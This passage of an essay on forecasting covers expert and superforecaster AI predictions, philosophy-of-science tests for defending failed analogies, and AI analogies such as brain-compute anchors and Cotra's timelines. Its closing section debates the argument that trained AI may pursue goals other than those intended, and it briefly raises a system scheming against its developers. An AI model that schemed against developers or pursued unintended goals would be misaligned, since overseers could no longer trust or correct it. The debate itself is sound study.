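|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters did but climate technology worse, so their record on AI isn't enough reason to trust experts on technology in general. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, but it came only in AI. Perhaps people who work on a technology are generally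 hopeful about it. If so, the experts' better forecasts on AI were partly luck.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat two very crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or things that change slowly, which favored these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, much more than choosing the better group would have.

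The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question was about AI that can outdo a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it comes after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

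The panel also made a forecast that was quick to check. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that AI systems can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so most of the growth the panel had expected by December had already happened.

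### Does short-term accuracy say anything about the long term?

The first answers to the 2022 tournament's questions haven't yet shown whose view of 2100 to believe, though that was one hope behind it. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

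Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions despite this result. Thirty-eight questions measure skill noisily, especially when several depend on the same surprise about AI, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Even a strong correlation would only have shown what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, and they might all be wrong.

People who disagree about what will happen this century often agree about the next few years. The tournament participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides expect the same outcome, seeing it happen gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 and favours neither side. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback in this field is slow and good proxies for the long run are hard to find.

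A few questions do separate the two groups. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts' median forecast was 9 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts' outlook by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, and we will have learned almost nothing. Anyone with a strong intuition about the distant future could help test it by naming an event that they expect within a few years and their critics don't.

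Until then, Kahneman and Klein's account gives some reason for caution about the superforecasters. They earned the title on geopolitical questions that closed within months, which prepared them very well for similar questions. Their forecasts for 2100 may be another case of fractionated expertise, where success at one task mainly makes people more confident at a very different one.

### Auditing one forecaster

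In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his answer to a question from the panel's second round. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, only one of which had been solved. The question was how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help to, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Mayland said 2, 40 and 80 percent. The experts' medians, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), were about 10, 20 and 60 percent.

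Mayland reasoned out much of his 40 percent estimate, so it isn't pure intuition. But he says he weighed the considerations in his head, and he can't derive the number from anything. Auditing the estimate therefore requires asking where he could have learned to read each cue. He doesn't describe his training, so the middle columns of the table below are inferences from how superforecasters usually qualify.

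| Cue | Where he could have learned to read it | Feedback there | How far this case departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Clay rules, which require a two-year wait after publication | Forecasting tournaments, where fine print often decides a question | Quick and clear | Hardly at all |
| A remark by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, in January 2025 that one problem might fall within about a year and a half | Sizing up public figures' claims on other questions | Clear for some claims, rare for claims about mathematics | A fair way |
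| Rising AI scores on mathematical tests | Following AI for a few years | Recent, and mostly showing that superforecasters had been too cautious | A long way, since the prize problems can take up whole careers |
| A sense that very powerful AI is likely by 2040 | Nowhere | None | Completely |

On this audit, the 2 percent deserves nearly full trust. A prize by the end of 2027 would have needed a published solution by the end of 2025, and Mayland had noticed this. The 40 percent deserves much less trust, because he named Hassabis's remark as the biggest influence on his forecast, and his skill at judging such remarks is uncertain. A sensible reader would have settled between his figure and the panel's 20 percent. The 80 percent was an informed opinion, but readers had no particular reason to trust it over the experts' 60 percent.

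Solutions came faster than almost anyone had expected. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI system Claude (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* covers both). Hassabis's remark was broadly right, though he was a few months early and a rival company produced the first solution.

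Mayland's score is still mostly undecided. His 2 percent for 2027 will almost certainly get a Brier score of 0.0004, against 0.01 for the experts' 10 percent, but that is because he read the rules, not because he had any insight into AI. The 2030 question depends on whether the Clay Institute accepts a solution in time. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said it hasn't decided what to do about AI and the prize. If the institute does accept a solution in time, the result will favour Mayland's 40 percent over the panel's 20 by only about 2 to 1.

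In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems, and one specialist on the panel wrote that current AI seemed unable to do creative mathematics of this kind at all. Shanteau listed mathematicians among people with real skill, and their sense of how hard a problem is comes from long practice with accurate feedback. But they acquired that sense by watching people attempt the problems, and now AI was attempting the same ones.

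## Judging a defence of an analogy whose prediction failed

In 2025 a specialist doubted that current AI could do the creative mathematics that the Clay problems require. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The specialist could then fairly reply that the remark was about the AI of 2025. People who argue from analogies often have a reply like this when a prediction fails. The reply may well be right, but it needs checking too, because it is easy to find a plausible excuse for a bad analogy.

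### Why one failure seldom refutes an analogy

Newton and his followers treated a ray of light as a swarm of tiny projectiles. Their theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the rival wave theory implied the opposite. In the nineteenth century the physicist Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light is faster in air. His colleague François Arago seems to have concluded that light could not consist of projectiles.

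The French physicist Pierre Duhem thought this was rash. Nobody can work out the speed of light in water from the projectile comparison alone. Newton's followers had combined it with other claims, so Foucault's result showed only that at least one claim in the set was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Duhem as saying that physicists could undoubtedly have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's experiment, if they had cared to.

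Philosophers call these further premises auxiliary assumptions. The prediction that long nanotubes will cause mesothelioma in rats within two years depends on several of them as well as on the asbestos analogy. The dose must be high enough, the tubes must not clump together, and the rats must live long enough for tumours to grow. If the rats stayed healthy, any of these assumptions could be wrong, or the analogy could be.

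The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He held that a person can keep any belief by changing enough others. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none, might give up the belief, or might instead decide that they are on the wrong street or even hallucinating. Quine didn't think all such changes were equally sensible, and he noted that people generally prefer the smallest and simplest one.

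Duhem and Quine are right that a failed prediction doesn't by itself prove an analogy wrong, but it can still make the analogy much less likely to be right. A defence such as "the dose was too low" is also a claim that somebody can check.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. They kept the laws and questioned the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 Johann Galle looked for it and found Neptune.

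Mercury's orbit also differed from what Newton's theory predicted. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun was moving around the sun slightly faster than expected. Astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, this time between Mercury and the sun, but they never found it. Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought it was unscientific to save a refuted theory by adding an assumption ad hoc, meaning just for that purpose. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he allowed scientists to keep a theory and change an auxiliary assumption, so long as they aimed at new predictions that could fail. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach presented the Neptune hypothesis as a problem for Popper because it was ad hoc yet successful. *Howson and Urbach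 vs Popper* (2018) answers them with Popper's own rule, which accepts an auxiliary assumption if it doesn't make the theory harder to test. The Neptune hypothesis made Newton's theory easier to test, because astronomers could use it to work out where to look. Mayer (2012) adds that what Galle saw through the telescope did not depend on whether Newton's laws were true.

Vulcan passes Popper's rule as well, since astronomers could look for it too. To tell the two apart we need a further requirement, and Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who had learned much from Popper, supplied one. He thought astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory for decades despite the trouble with Mercury, so he wanted a test that did not condemn a theory for a single failure. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, looks at the whole series of versions that a theory goes through and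 asks two things about each change:

1. Does the new version predict something that the old one did not? If so, the change is theoretically progressive.
2. Has any of that turned out to be true? If so, the change is empirically progressive.

A change that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. Proposing Neptune met both conditions, while proposing Vulcan met only the first. Before anyone had searched for either planet, Lakatos's test could not have told the two proposals apart any better than Popper's.

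The prediction must also be new, meaning that it was improbable given what people already knew. Predicting a second white swan after seeing the first does not count. Edmond Halley met this standard when he used Newton's theory and a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate that the comet would return about 72 years later. Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a well-known fact can also count if nobody devised the theory's central ideas to explain it. Mercury's orbit therefore counts in favour of general relativity, because Einstein had designed the theory to solve other problems. By the same standard, the facts that led someone to choose an analogy do not count in its favour.

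A story by Lakatos shows why it isn't enough for an excuse to be testable. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978), an imaginary physicist finds that a small planet has strayed from the path calculated using Newton's theory. The physicist blames a second planet, too small for existing telescopes, but a bigger telescope finds nothing. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet, but a satellite finds no cloud. Next, the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but another satellite finds no field. Finding the planet, the cloud or the field would have been a triumph for Newton's theory. Lakatos argued that no observation could force the physicist to give the theory up. The story also shows that testable excuses can follow one another indefinitely, so somebody has to count how many come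 true.

### Five common defences

| Defence | Check |
|---|---|
| The analogy never predicted that. | Look for what its supporters wrote before the outcome, with a date. |
| The time has not come. | Ask for a date, or for a sign that should appear first. |
| It holds only for a narrower range of cases. | Ask what the narrower version forbids. |
| A difference between the two cases explains the miss. | Ask whether that difference also undoes the successes. |
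| It was only an illustration. | Withdraw any support it gave to the conclusion. |

Thomas Reid could honestly use the first defence. His conclusion about life on other planets was so cautious that a lifeless Mars hardly counts against him, though for the same reason a Mars full of animals would not have earned him much credit. If nobody wrote down a prediction, we can still work out what the connecting mechanism implies. The asbestos mechanism implies that long, durable nanotubes can cause cancer, so a supporter of the analogy is committed to that prediction.

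Answering a failed prediction with "not yet" protects a false idea just as well as a true one, unless the defence includes a date or a sign to look for. Followers of Copernicus had to give this answer for nearly three centuries. His theory, published in 1543, had the Earth going round the sun, so the nearest stars should have seemed to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Astronomers didn't measure this shift until 1838, because the stars are so far away that it was too small for earlier instruments. No Copernican could have named that date, but they could expect the shift to appear once instruments were good enough.

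Lakatos studied the third defence in mathematics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) goes through his example. Mathematicians had conjectured that for any solid with flat faces,

$$V - E + F = 2$$

where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A defender can limit the claim to solids without a hole, and this narrower version still forbids something. Two triangular pyramids joined along one edge have no hole, and they give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. If the defender says that this isn't a proper solid either, and goes on excluding every awkward shape, the claim will end up covering only the solids for which the formula works.

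Narrowing a claim can also exclude cases where it holds. A cube with a square hole drilled straight through it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, so the formula works despite the hole. With nanotubes, narrowing the claim to "they act like asbestos if they are long, thin and durable" is useful because a harmless batch of such tubes would count against it. "They act like asbestos under the right conditions" can't be tested until someone says what the conditions are.

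The analogy between the Earth and the Moon illustrates the fourth defence. It correctly suggested that the Moon has mountains, but also that it has seas, which it does not. The Moon has almost no atmosphere, so liquid water would soon boil away. This explains why the prediction of seas failed without casting doubt on the mountains, which cast shadows with or without air. But if a batch of long nanotubes had failed to cause tumours in rats, a supporter of the asbestos analogy might have replied that rodents react to fibres quite differently from people. That might explain the failure, but then the tumours that other nanotubes caused in rats and mice would tell us little about people either.

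A teacher who compares electric current with water in a pipe can reasonably defend the analogy as only an illustration. But if an analogy has raised someone's estimate from 10 percent to 25 percent, and they then call it only an illustration, they should return their estimate to 10 percent.

Defenders often use several of these replies together, but the replies may be incompatible. For example, a defender who says "the time has not come" concedes that the analogy implied the prediction, so they can't also say that it never did.

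### What a defence costs

Bayes' rule shows how much an excuse can recover. The figures here are invented. Call an analogy apt if its connecting mechanism really does work in the target, and suppose that someone gives this a probability of 60 percent. The prediction has a 90 percent chance of coming true if the analogy is apt and 40 percent if it isn't. It fails. A failure had a 10 percent chance if the analogy is apt and 60 percent if it isn't, so

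$$P(\text{apt} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.06}{0.30} = 20\%$$

A supporter now offers an excuse. Before the result it had a 20 percent chance of being true, and if it was true, even an apt analogy had a 90 percent chance of missing. The chance of a miss with an apt analogy was therefore higher than 10 percent:

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

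Putting 0.26 in place of 0.1 gives

$$P(\text{apt} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.26}{0.6 \times 0.26 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.156}{0.396} \approx 39\%$$

The excuse restores nearly half of what the analogy lost. The result depends heavily on the 20 percent, which must be the probability a sensible person would have assigned to the excuse before the prediction failed. The excuse will seem more likely after the failure, but using that higher figure would count the failure twice. An excuse with a 5 percent chance beforehand would bring the analogy back only to 26 percent. The original 90 percent also matters. If the forecaster said 90 rather than 100 because experiments sometimes go wrong, that figure already accounts, at least in part, for the excuse that the experiment went wrong.

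The 39 percent is an average over two possibilities. If the excuse turns out to be false, the probability that the analogy is apt falls back to 20 percent, and if it turns out to be true, the probability rises to 69 percent, higher than before the failure. It can rise this far because the calculation assumes that the excuse makes a miss more likely only if the analogy is apt. The analogy and the excuse together predict the miss better than the alternative does, much as Newton's laws and Neptune together predicted the path of Uranus. Most excuses support the analogy less. A spoiled experiment, for example, would probably have failed whether or not the analogy was apt. If spoiling made the chance of a miss 90 percent either way, the probability that the analogy is apt is 37 percent before anyone checks, and proof that the experiment was spoiled only returns it to 60.

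Accepting an excuse also means that a successful prediction would have been weaker evidence for the analogy. If the analogy is apt, the prediction now has a 74 percent chance of coming true rather than 90, so a success would have raised the probability that the analogy is apt from 60 percent to 74 instead of 77.

If three independent predictions fail, and each time the supporter has a new excuse as good as this one, confidence in the analogy should fall to 39 percent, then 22, then 11. Lakatos made a similar complaint about Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would sink into absolute poverty, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another. Each prediction failed and Marxists explained each failure, but in Lakatos's view they never went on to predict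 anything surprising that came true.

### Heat as a fluid

Heat flows through a wall from hot to cold at a rate proportional to the difference in temperature, much as water flows through a pipe from high pressure to low at a rate proportional to the difference in pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this analogy as extremely influential in the development of the theory of heat conduction. But physicists found that the amount of heat, unlike the amount of a fluid, can change as it flows. Rubbing two things together produces heat, and a steam engine uses some up in doing work. Mary Hesse concluded that the analogy was no longer acceptable.

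A defender can reply that this difference affects only some of the conclusions, so we need to see which ones relied on the amount of heat staying the same. The theory of conduction certainly did. Imagine a thin slice of a metal bar with insulated sides. The heat that enters one face of the slice, minus the heat that leaves the other, must equal the heat that builds up inside. From this, and the rule that flow is proportional to the difference in temperature, one gets

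$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \alpha \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

where *u* is the temperature at position *x* and time *t*, and *α* depends on the material. The argument needs heat neither to appear nor to disappear inside the slice. In a solid bar where nothing is rubbing, burning or doing work, that is true, even though it is not true of heat in general.

So physicists can keep a narrower version, in which heat moves like a fluid wherever it is not being converted to or from another form of energy. This version can be tested, because it predicts that once the temperatures in the bar have settled, heat will leave one end exactly as fast as it enters the other. The equation is still in everyday use.

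The difference caused a more serious problem in another case. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine with a water wheel. He assumed that heat "fell" from the hot boiler to the cold condenser and drove the engine on the way, without any of it being used up. He concluded that the greatest possible efficiency of an engine depends only on the two temperatures. This conclusion is correct, but his argument for it failed once physicists rejected the assumption that heat is conserved. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius gave a different argument for the same conclusion.

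Hesse was right to reject the analogy as an account of what heat is, but it survived as an account of how heat spreads through a solid because physicists could say exactly where it would fail.

### Atoms as tuning forks

A glowing gas gives off light at a few sharp frequencies, which show up as separate lines in its spectrum. The physicists who compared atoms to tuning forks looked for a musical pattern in these lines. A vibrating string, for example, sounds at a lowest frequency, the fundamental, and at whole-number multiples of it. In 1871 the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney found that three of hydrogen's lines had frequencies almost exactly in the ratio 20 to 27 to 32, so they could be the 20th, 27th and 32nd multiples of a single fundamental.

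Hydrogen has another visible line between the last two, and its frequency on the same scale is 30.24. A defender could say that the true fundamental is 25 times lower and that most of its multiples don't appear in the spectrum. The four lines then become multiples 500, 675, 756 and 800. But any set of lines will fit to within the error of measurement if the fundamental is low enough, so no set of lines could count against this defence. Stoney's match was also less remarkable than it looked, because a spectrum with many lines will contain some simple ratios by luck. In 1881 Arthur Schuster compared such ratios with what chance would produce and found no good evidence for the musical pattern.

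In 1885 a Swiss schoolteacher, Johann Balmer, found a formula that fits all four lines. Written in terms of frequency, it is

$$f \propto \frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{n^2}, \qquad n = 3, 4, 5, 6$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by 144 gives 20, 27, 30.24 and 32. Stoney's ratios were accurate, but they come from this formula and have nothing to do with musical notes. In the formula, further lines get closer together as they approach a limit of 36, whereas the multiples of a fundamental are evenly spaced and have no upper limit. Quantum theory later explained each line as the result of a jump between two energy levels in the atom.

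The hydrogen lines did not follow the musical pattern even within a narrower range, so much less of this analogy survived than of the heat analogy. It had given physicists a reason to look for simple numerical patterns in spectra, and they found one, though not the one they expected. The tuning fork was therefore useful for deciding what to measure, but anyone who had concluded from it that atoms vibrate like instruments had to give that conclusion up.

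### How long to wait

A defence is justified when an independent check shows that the assumption blamed for the failed prediction was false, as happened with Neptune. It is also fair to blame something that was already part of the mechanism before the result came in, such as the shortness of the nanotubes in Muller's study.

A young idea deserves some patience even without either of these. In his 1973 talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, published by LSE, Lakatos said that critics should treat new research programmes leniently because they may need decades before their predictions start to succeed. This is reasonable because the auxiliary assumptions used with a new analogy are usually crude, so they are more likely to be the cause of an early failed prediction than of a later one.

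Verdicts can also change. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that scores had risen so much between generations that heredity could not be the cause. By Lakatos's test, the environmental programme was now ahead.

Lakatos never said how long to wait for a failing idea to recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that standards without a time limit are only "verbal ornaments". If we apply them strictly, we will abandon ideas that would have recovered, but otherwise a supporter of a failing idea can defend it for ever without breaking any rule.

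Lakatos replied that people can use his test to judge how an idea is doing, but not to decide what to do about it. He thought a person may rationally stay with a degenerating programme but must not deny its "poor public record". He also thought journals should refuse to publish such work and foundations should refuse to fund it. This is hard to reconcile with his wish for patience, because a programme with no money and nowhere to publish has little chance of recovering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lakatos treats Feyerabend's objection as an open problem.

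This problem matters less to someone who only has to decide how far to rely on an analogy today. A researcher can reasonably spend years on an idea with a 20 percent chance of being right. A factory manager deciding whether to buy respirators can use the same 20 percent now and revise it later, without waiting to find out whether the idea has failed for good. The manager can also ask the analogy's supporters to set a deadline by saying what should have happened by a certain year if they are right. Copernicans were right but would almost certainly have set their deadline too early, so a missed deadline should lower the probability further rather than end the inquiry.

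## Three disputed analogies about artificial intelligence

Some analogies about AI are old enough to check against what has happened since. One uses the brain to estimate how much computing power AI needs. Another uses human evolution to predict what trained systems will want. A third compares language models (programs that learn to predict text) to parrots.

### The brain as a measure of computing power

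In the early 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec was trying to make a computer perceive depth, but his machine was far too slow. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that researchers lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how Moravec came to disagree and used the brain to estimate how much faster computers needed to be.

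His best-documented calculation starts with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explains, the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes

$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second}$$

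Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the human retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take about 100 trillion. He predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

A date for fast hardware is a date for AI only if hardware sets the pace, and he had some evidence that it did. A million instructions a second had been enough for a robot to follow a white line, and 100 million to follow a road. (He had a weaker check too. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion with about a thirtieth of the power he assigned to a brain, and he found it plausible that a champion can apply a thirtieth of a brain to chess. Nothing independent supports that fraction.)

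His forecasts changed a good deal over the years:

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | When, and in what machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, in a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | By about 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
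| 1998 | 100 trillion | In the 2020s, in a $1,000 computer |

These are mostly forecasts of hardware. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec's 1978 essay, went further and outlined a means of "achieving human equivalence, perhaps by the next decade". That forecast was wrong. The later hardware forecasts did well. A graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 does some 80 trillion calculations a second. But cheap computing on the scale of a brain did not produce a human-level machine, because somebody still had to find the right program and train it. Moravec foresaw part of this in 1998, when he expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in the robot, to do the learning, and each robot to run a copy of the result.

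In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities.) The essay consists of conversations that Yudkowsky invented. In the first, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010, whereas Moravec's own account of the same book gives 2020 or 2030. Both dates may come from the book, since the imaginary Moravec is talking about supercomputers, but an invented dialogue is not enough evidence that the real Moravec wrongly forecast AI by 2010.

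"Never works" is a claim about a track record, and in 2021 the record was short because many forecasts of this type were for dates still in the future. For example, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, a period that still has seven years left.

Yudkowsky's better argument, which does not depend on the record, is that computing power is no better a guide than energy use to when AGI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that a machine will differ from a brain as much in its use of computing power as in its use of energy. In his view, the computing power a machine needs depends on how much people know about building minds, and that knowledge keeps growing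 at a rate nobody can graph.

### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had tried to allow for growing knowledge in her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*. She estimated the computation needed to train a system, not run it, and compared it with several biological quantities, ranging from the computation one brain does in a lifetime to that of every brain in evolutionary history. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she divided 90 percent of the probability among these quantities and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then assumed that better methods would steadily reduce the computation needed. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the writer Scott Alexander, the report gave a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by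 2100.

Alexander reviewed the report this year in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He finds that Cotra got spending and chip prices nearly right, and so more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her big mistake was underestimating how quickly better methods reduce the computation a task needs. She assumed that efficiency would grow by about 30 percent a year, but it was tripling. She had started from a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, because she thought progress on a simple, well-defined test would overstate progress towards something as hard as AGI. Researchers later found that methods improve faster on hard tasks, where more remains to be discovered.

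Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve powers of ten. At steady rates, covering it takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

Cotra's model was more complicated than this and gave a later date than the first figure suggests. When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, he got a date of 2030.

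This defence passes the checks fairly well, although blaming one bad input is a familiar way to save an analogy. People had singled out the input beforehand. Cotra wrote in the report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". When she shortened her forecast in 2022, to 35 percent by 2036 and 50 percent by 2040, a reader of *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that others were measuring a doubling every year, while her figure was every two and a half years. Researchers could also measure the rate without knowing when AGI would come. The corrected date of 2030 deserves less credit, because many people already expected AGI around then and Lakatos wanted surprising predictions.

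Defenders don't all agree on what went wrong, either. In December 2025 Yudkowsky renewed his criticism in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, and one commenter replied that the report's dates were too late mainly because it left out AI that speeds up AI research. Davidson's update had already added this effect, and the median moved only from 2053 to 2043, so Alexander's explanation looks better.

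The same commenter considered this a poor way to predict AI, but better than any other. Its main support is a short document comparing natural and artificial devices in several fields, which suggests that the gap between them is usually modest. The commenter admits that this evidence is thin, and would like to see more devices and a check that the gap was similar in 1950. Another commenter answered that even the best available argument may deserve little weight, because people can find a far-fetched argument for almost any date, so hearing one for 2050 shouldn't change anyone's forecast much.

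Yudkowsky has made wrong forecasts too. He quotes his own from 1999, "nanowar, before 2015". In 2021 he mostly suspected that OpenAI's GPT design, scaled up to human size, would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level" (GPT-3 was OpenAI's 2020 model). Systems descended from that design have gone far beyond that level. He can correctly reply that he was talking about "the exact GPT architecture" and that developers added new kinds of training. This fits his view that people would find more efficient methods, but it narrows his claim to an experiment that nobody is likely to run. But he also wrote that Cotra's dates were probably too late, and most people who follow the subject now agree with him.

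Cotra's forecast of even odds by 2052 hasn't failed. In this spring's panel survey, the median expert still gave 2050 for AI that outdoes top professionals at every mainly non-physical job. But one of her inputs has failed, and forecasters with earlier dates have also largely stopped basing their estimates on the brain. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved their median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers. The project estimates the computing needed for that milestone from the length of the software tasks that AI can already complete.

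Cotra still uses the comparison, but more modestly. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimates that a ten-year-old's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model performs perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ for each token, a short piece of text. One second of the child's thinking therefore takes as many operations as 2,500 tokens. She uses this to judge how efficiently a model learned to play *Pokémon* and doesn't base any forecast dates on it.

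### Evolution as a model of training

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced people who invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, use this contrast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that AI developers will not get what they train for. In one of their examples, a taste for sugar led our ancestors to food that kept them alive, but we also enjoy sucralose, which gives us no energy. An AI trained to be helpful may likewise end up pursuing something that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

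*The Evolution Argument Sucks* sets out the usual form of the argument in order to attack it:

1. The "goal" of evolution is animals that copy their genes as much as possible.
2. Humans do not want to copy their genes as much as possible.
3. We have a goal for AI, and we develop AI in a similar way.
4. So AI will not share our goal.

The analogy assumes that AI training, like evolution, selects on behaviour. If two motives produce the same behaviour during training, training can't favour one over the other, and the difference shows only when circumstances change. The argument therefore holds only if AI training controls motives about as loosely as evolution did.

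Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution and AI training work too differently to support the analogy. Evolution adjusts genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning, and most of what that brain learns is lost at death. Developers adjust the network directly and keep the result. Pope estimates that a brain updates itself about 1.2 billion times in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step.

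Pope was mainly attacking the idea that AI's abilities will suddenly race ahead of anyone's control, as human abilities did once culture got going. Before culture, each generation's learning was lost. Suppose that people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn. Culture then moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution, which explains the human leap. AI developers have no such store of wasted learning to unlock. (Pope thought AI might still improve very fast, for example by doing AI research, but he saw no reason to expect this to follow the human pattern.)

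He thinks the same structure undermines the argument about motives. A woman who grows up in a modern city gets much of her training there, so she isn't a system that evolution finished training on the savanna and then moved. Her behaviour shows how a fresh learner turns out in new surroundings, but the argument needs an example of a trained system that goes wrong when it meets new surroundings. This is a strong objection by Bartha's standards, because he identifies something the mechanism needs and argues that the source case lacks it.

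Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with Pope that they should build causal models rather than argue over the degree of similarity. He still expected any large enough gain in ability to break every known method of making AI behave as intended. He also suspected that Pope couldn't see why people kept citing evolution because he had already learned much of its lesson from other sources. One reader objected that more capable systems had so far been easier to work with in almost every way. Another asked whether that would hold if a system were scheming against its developers. By this point the discussion had moved from evolution to AI itself.

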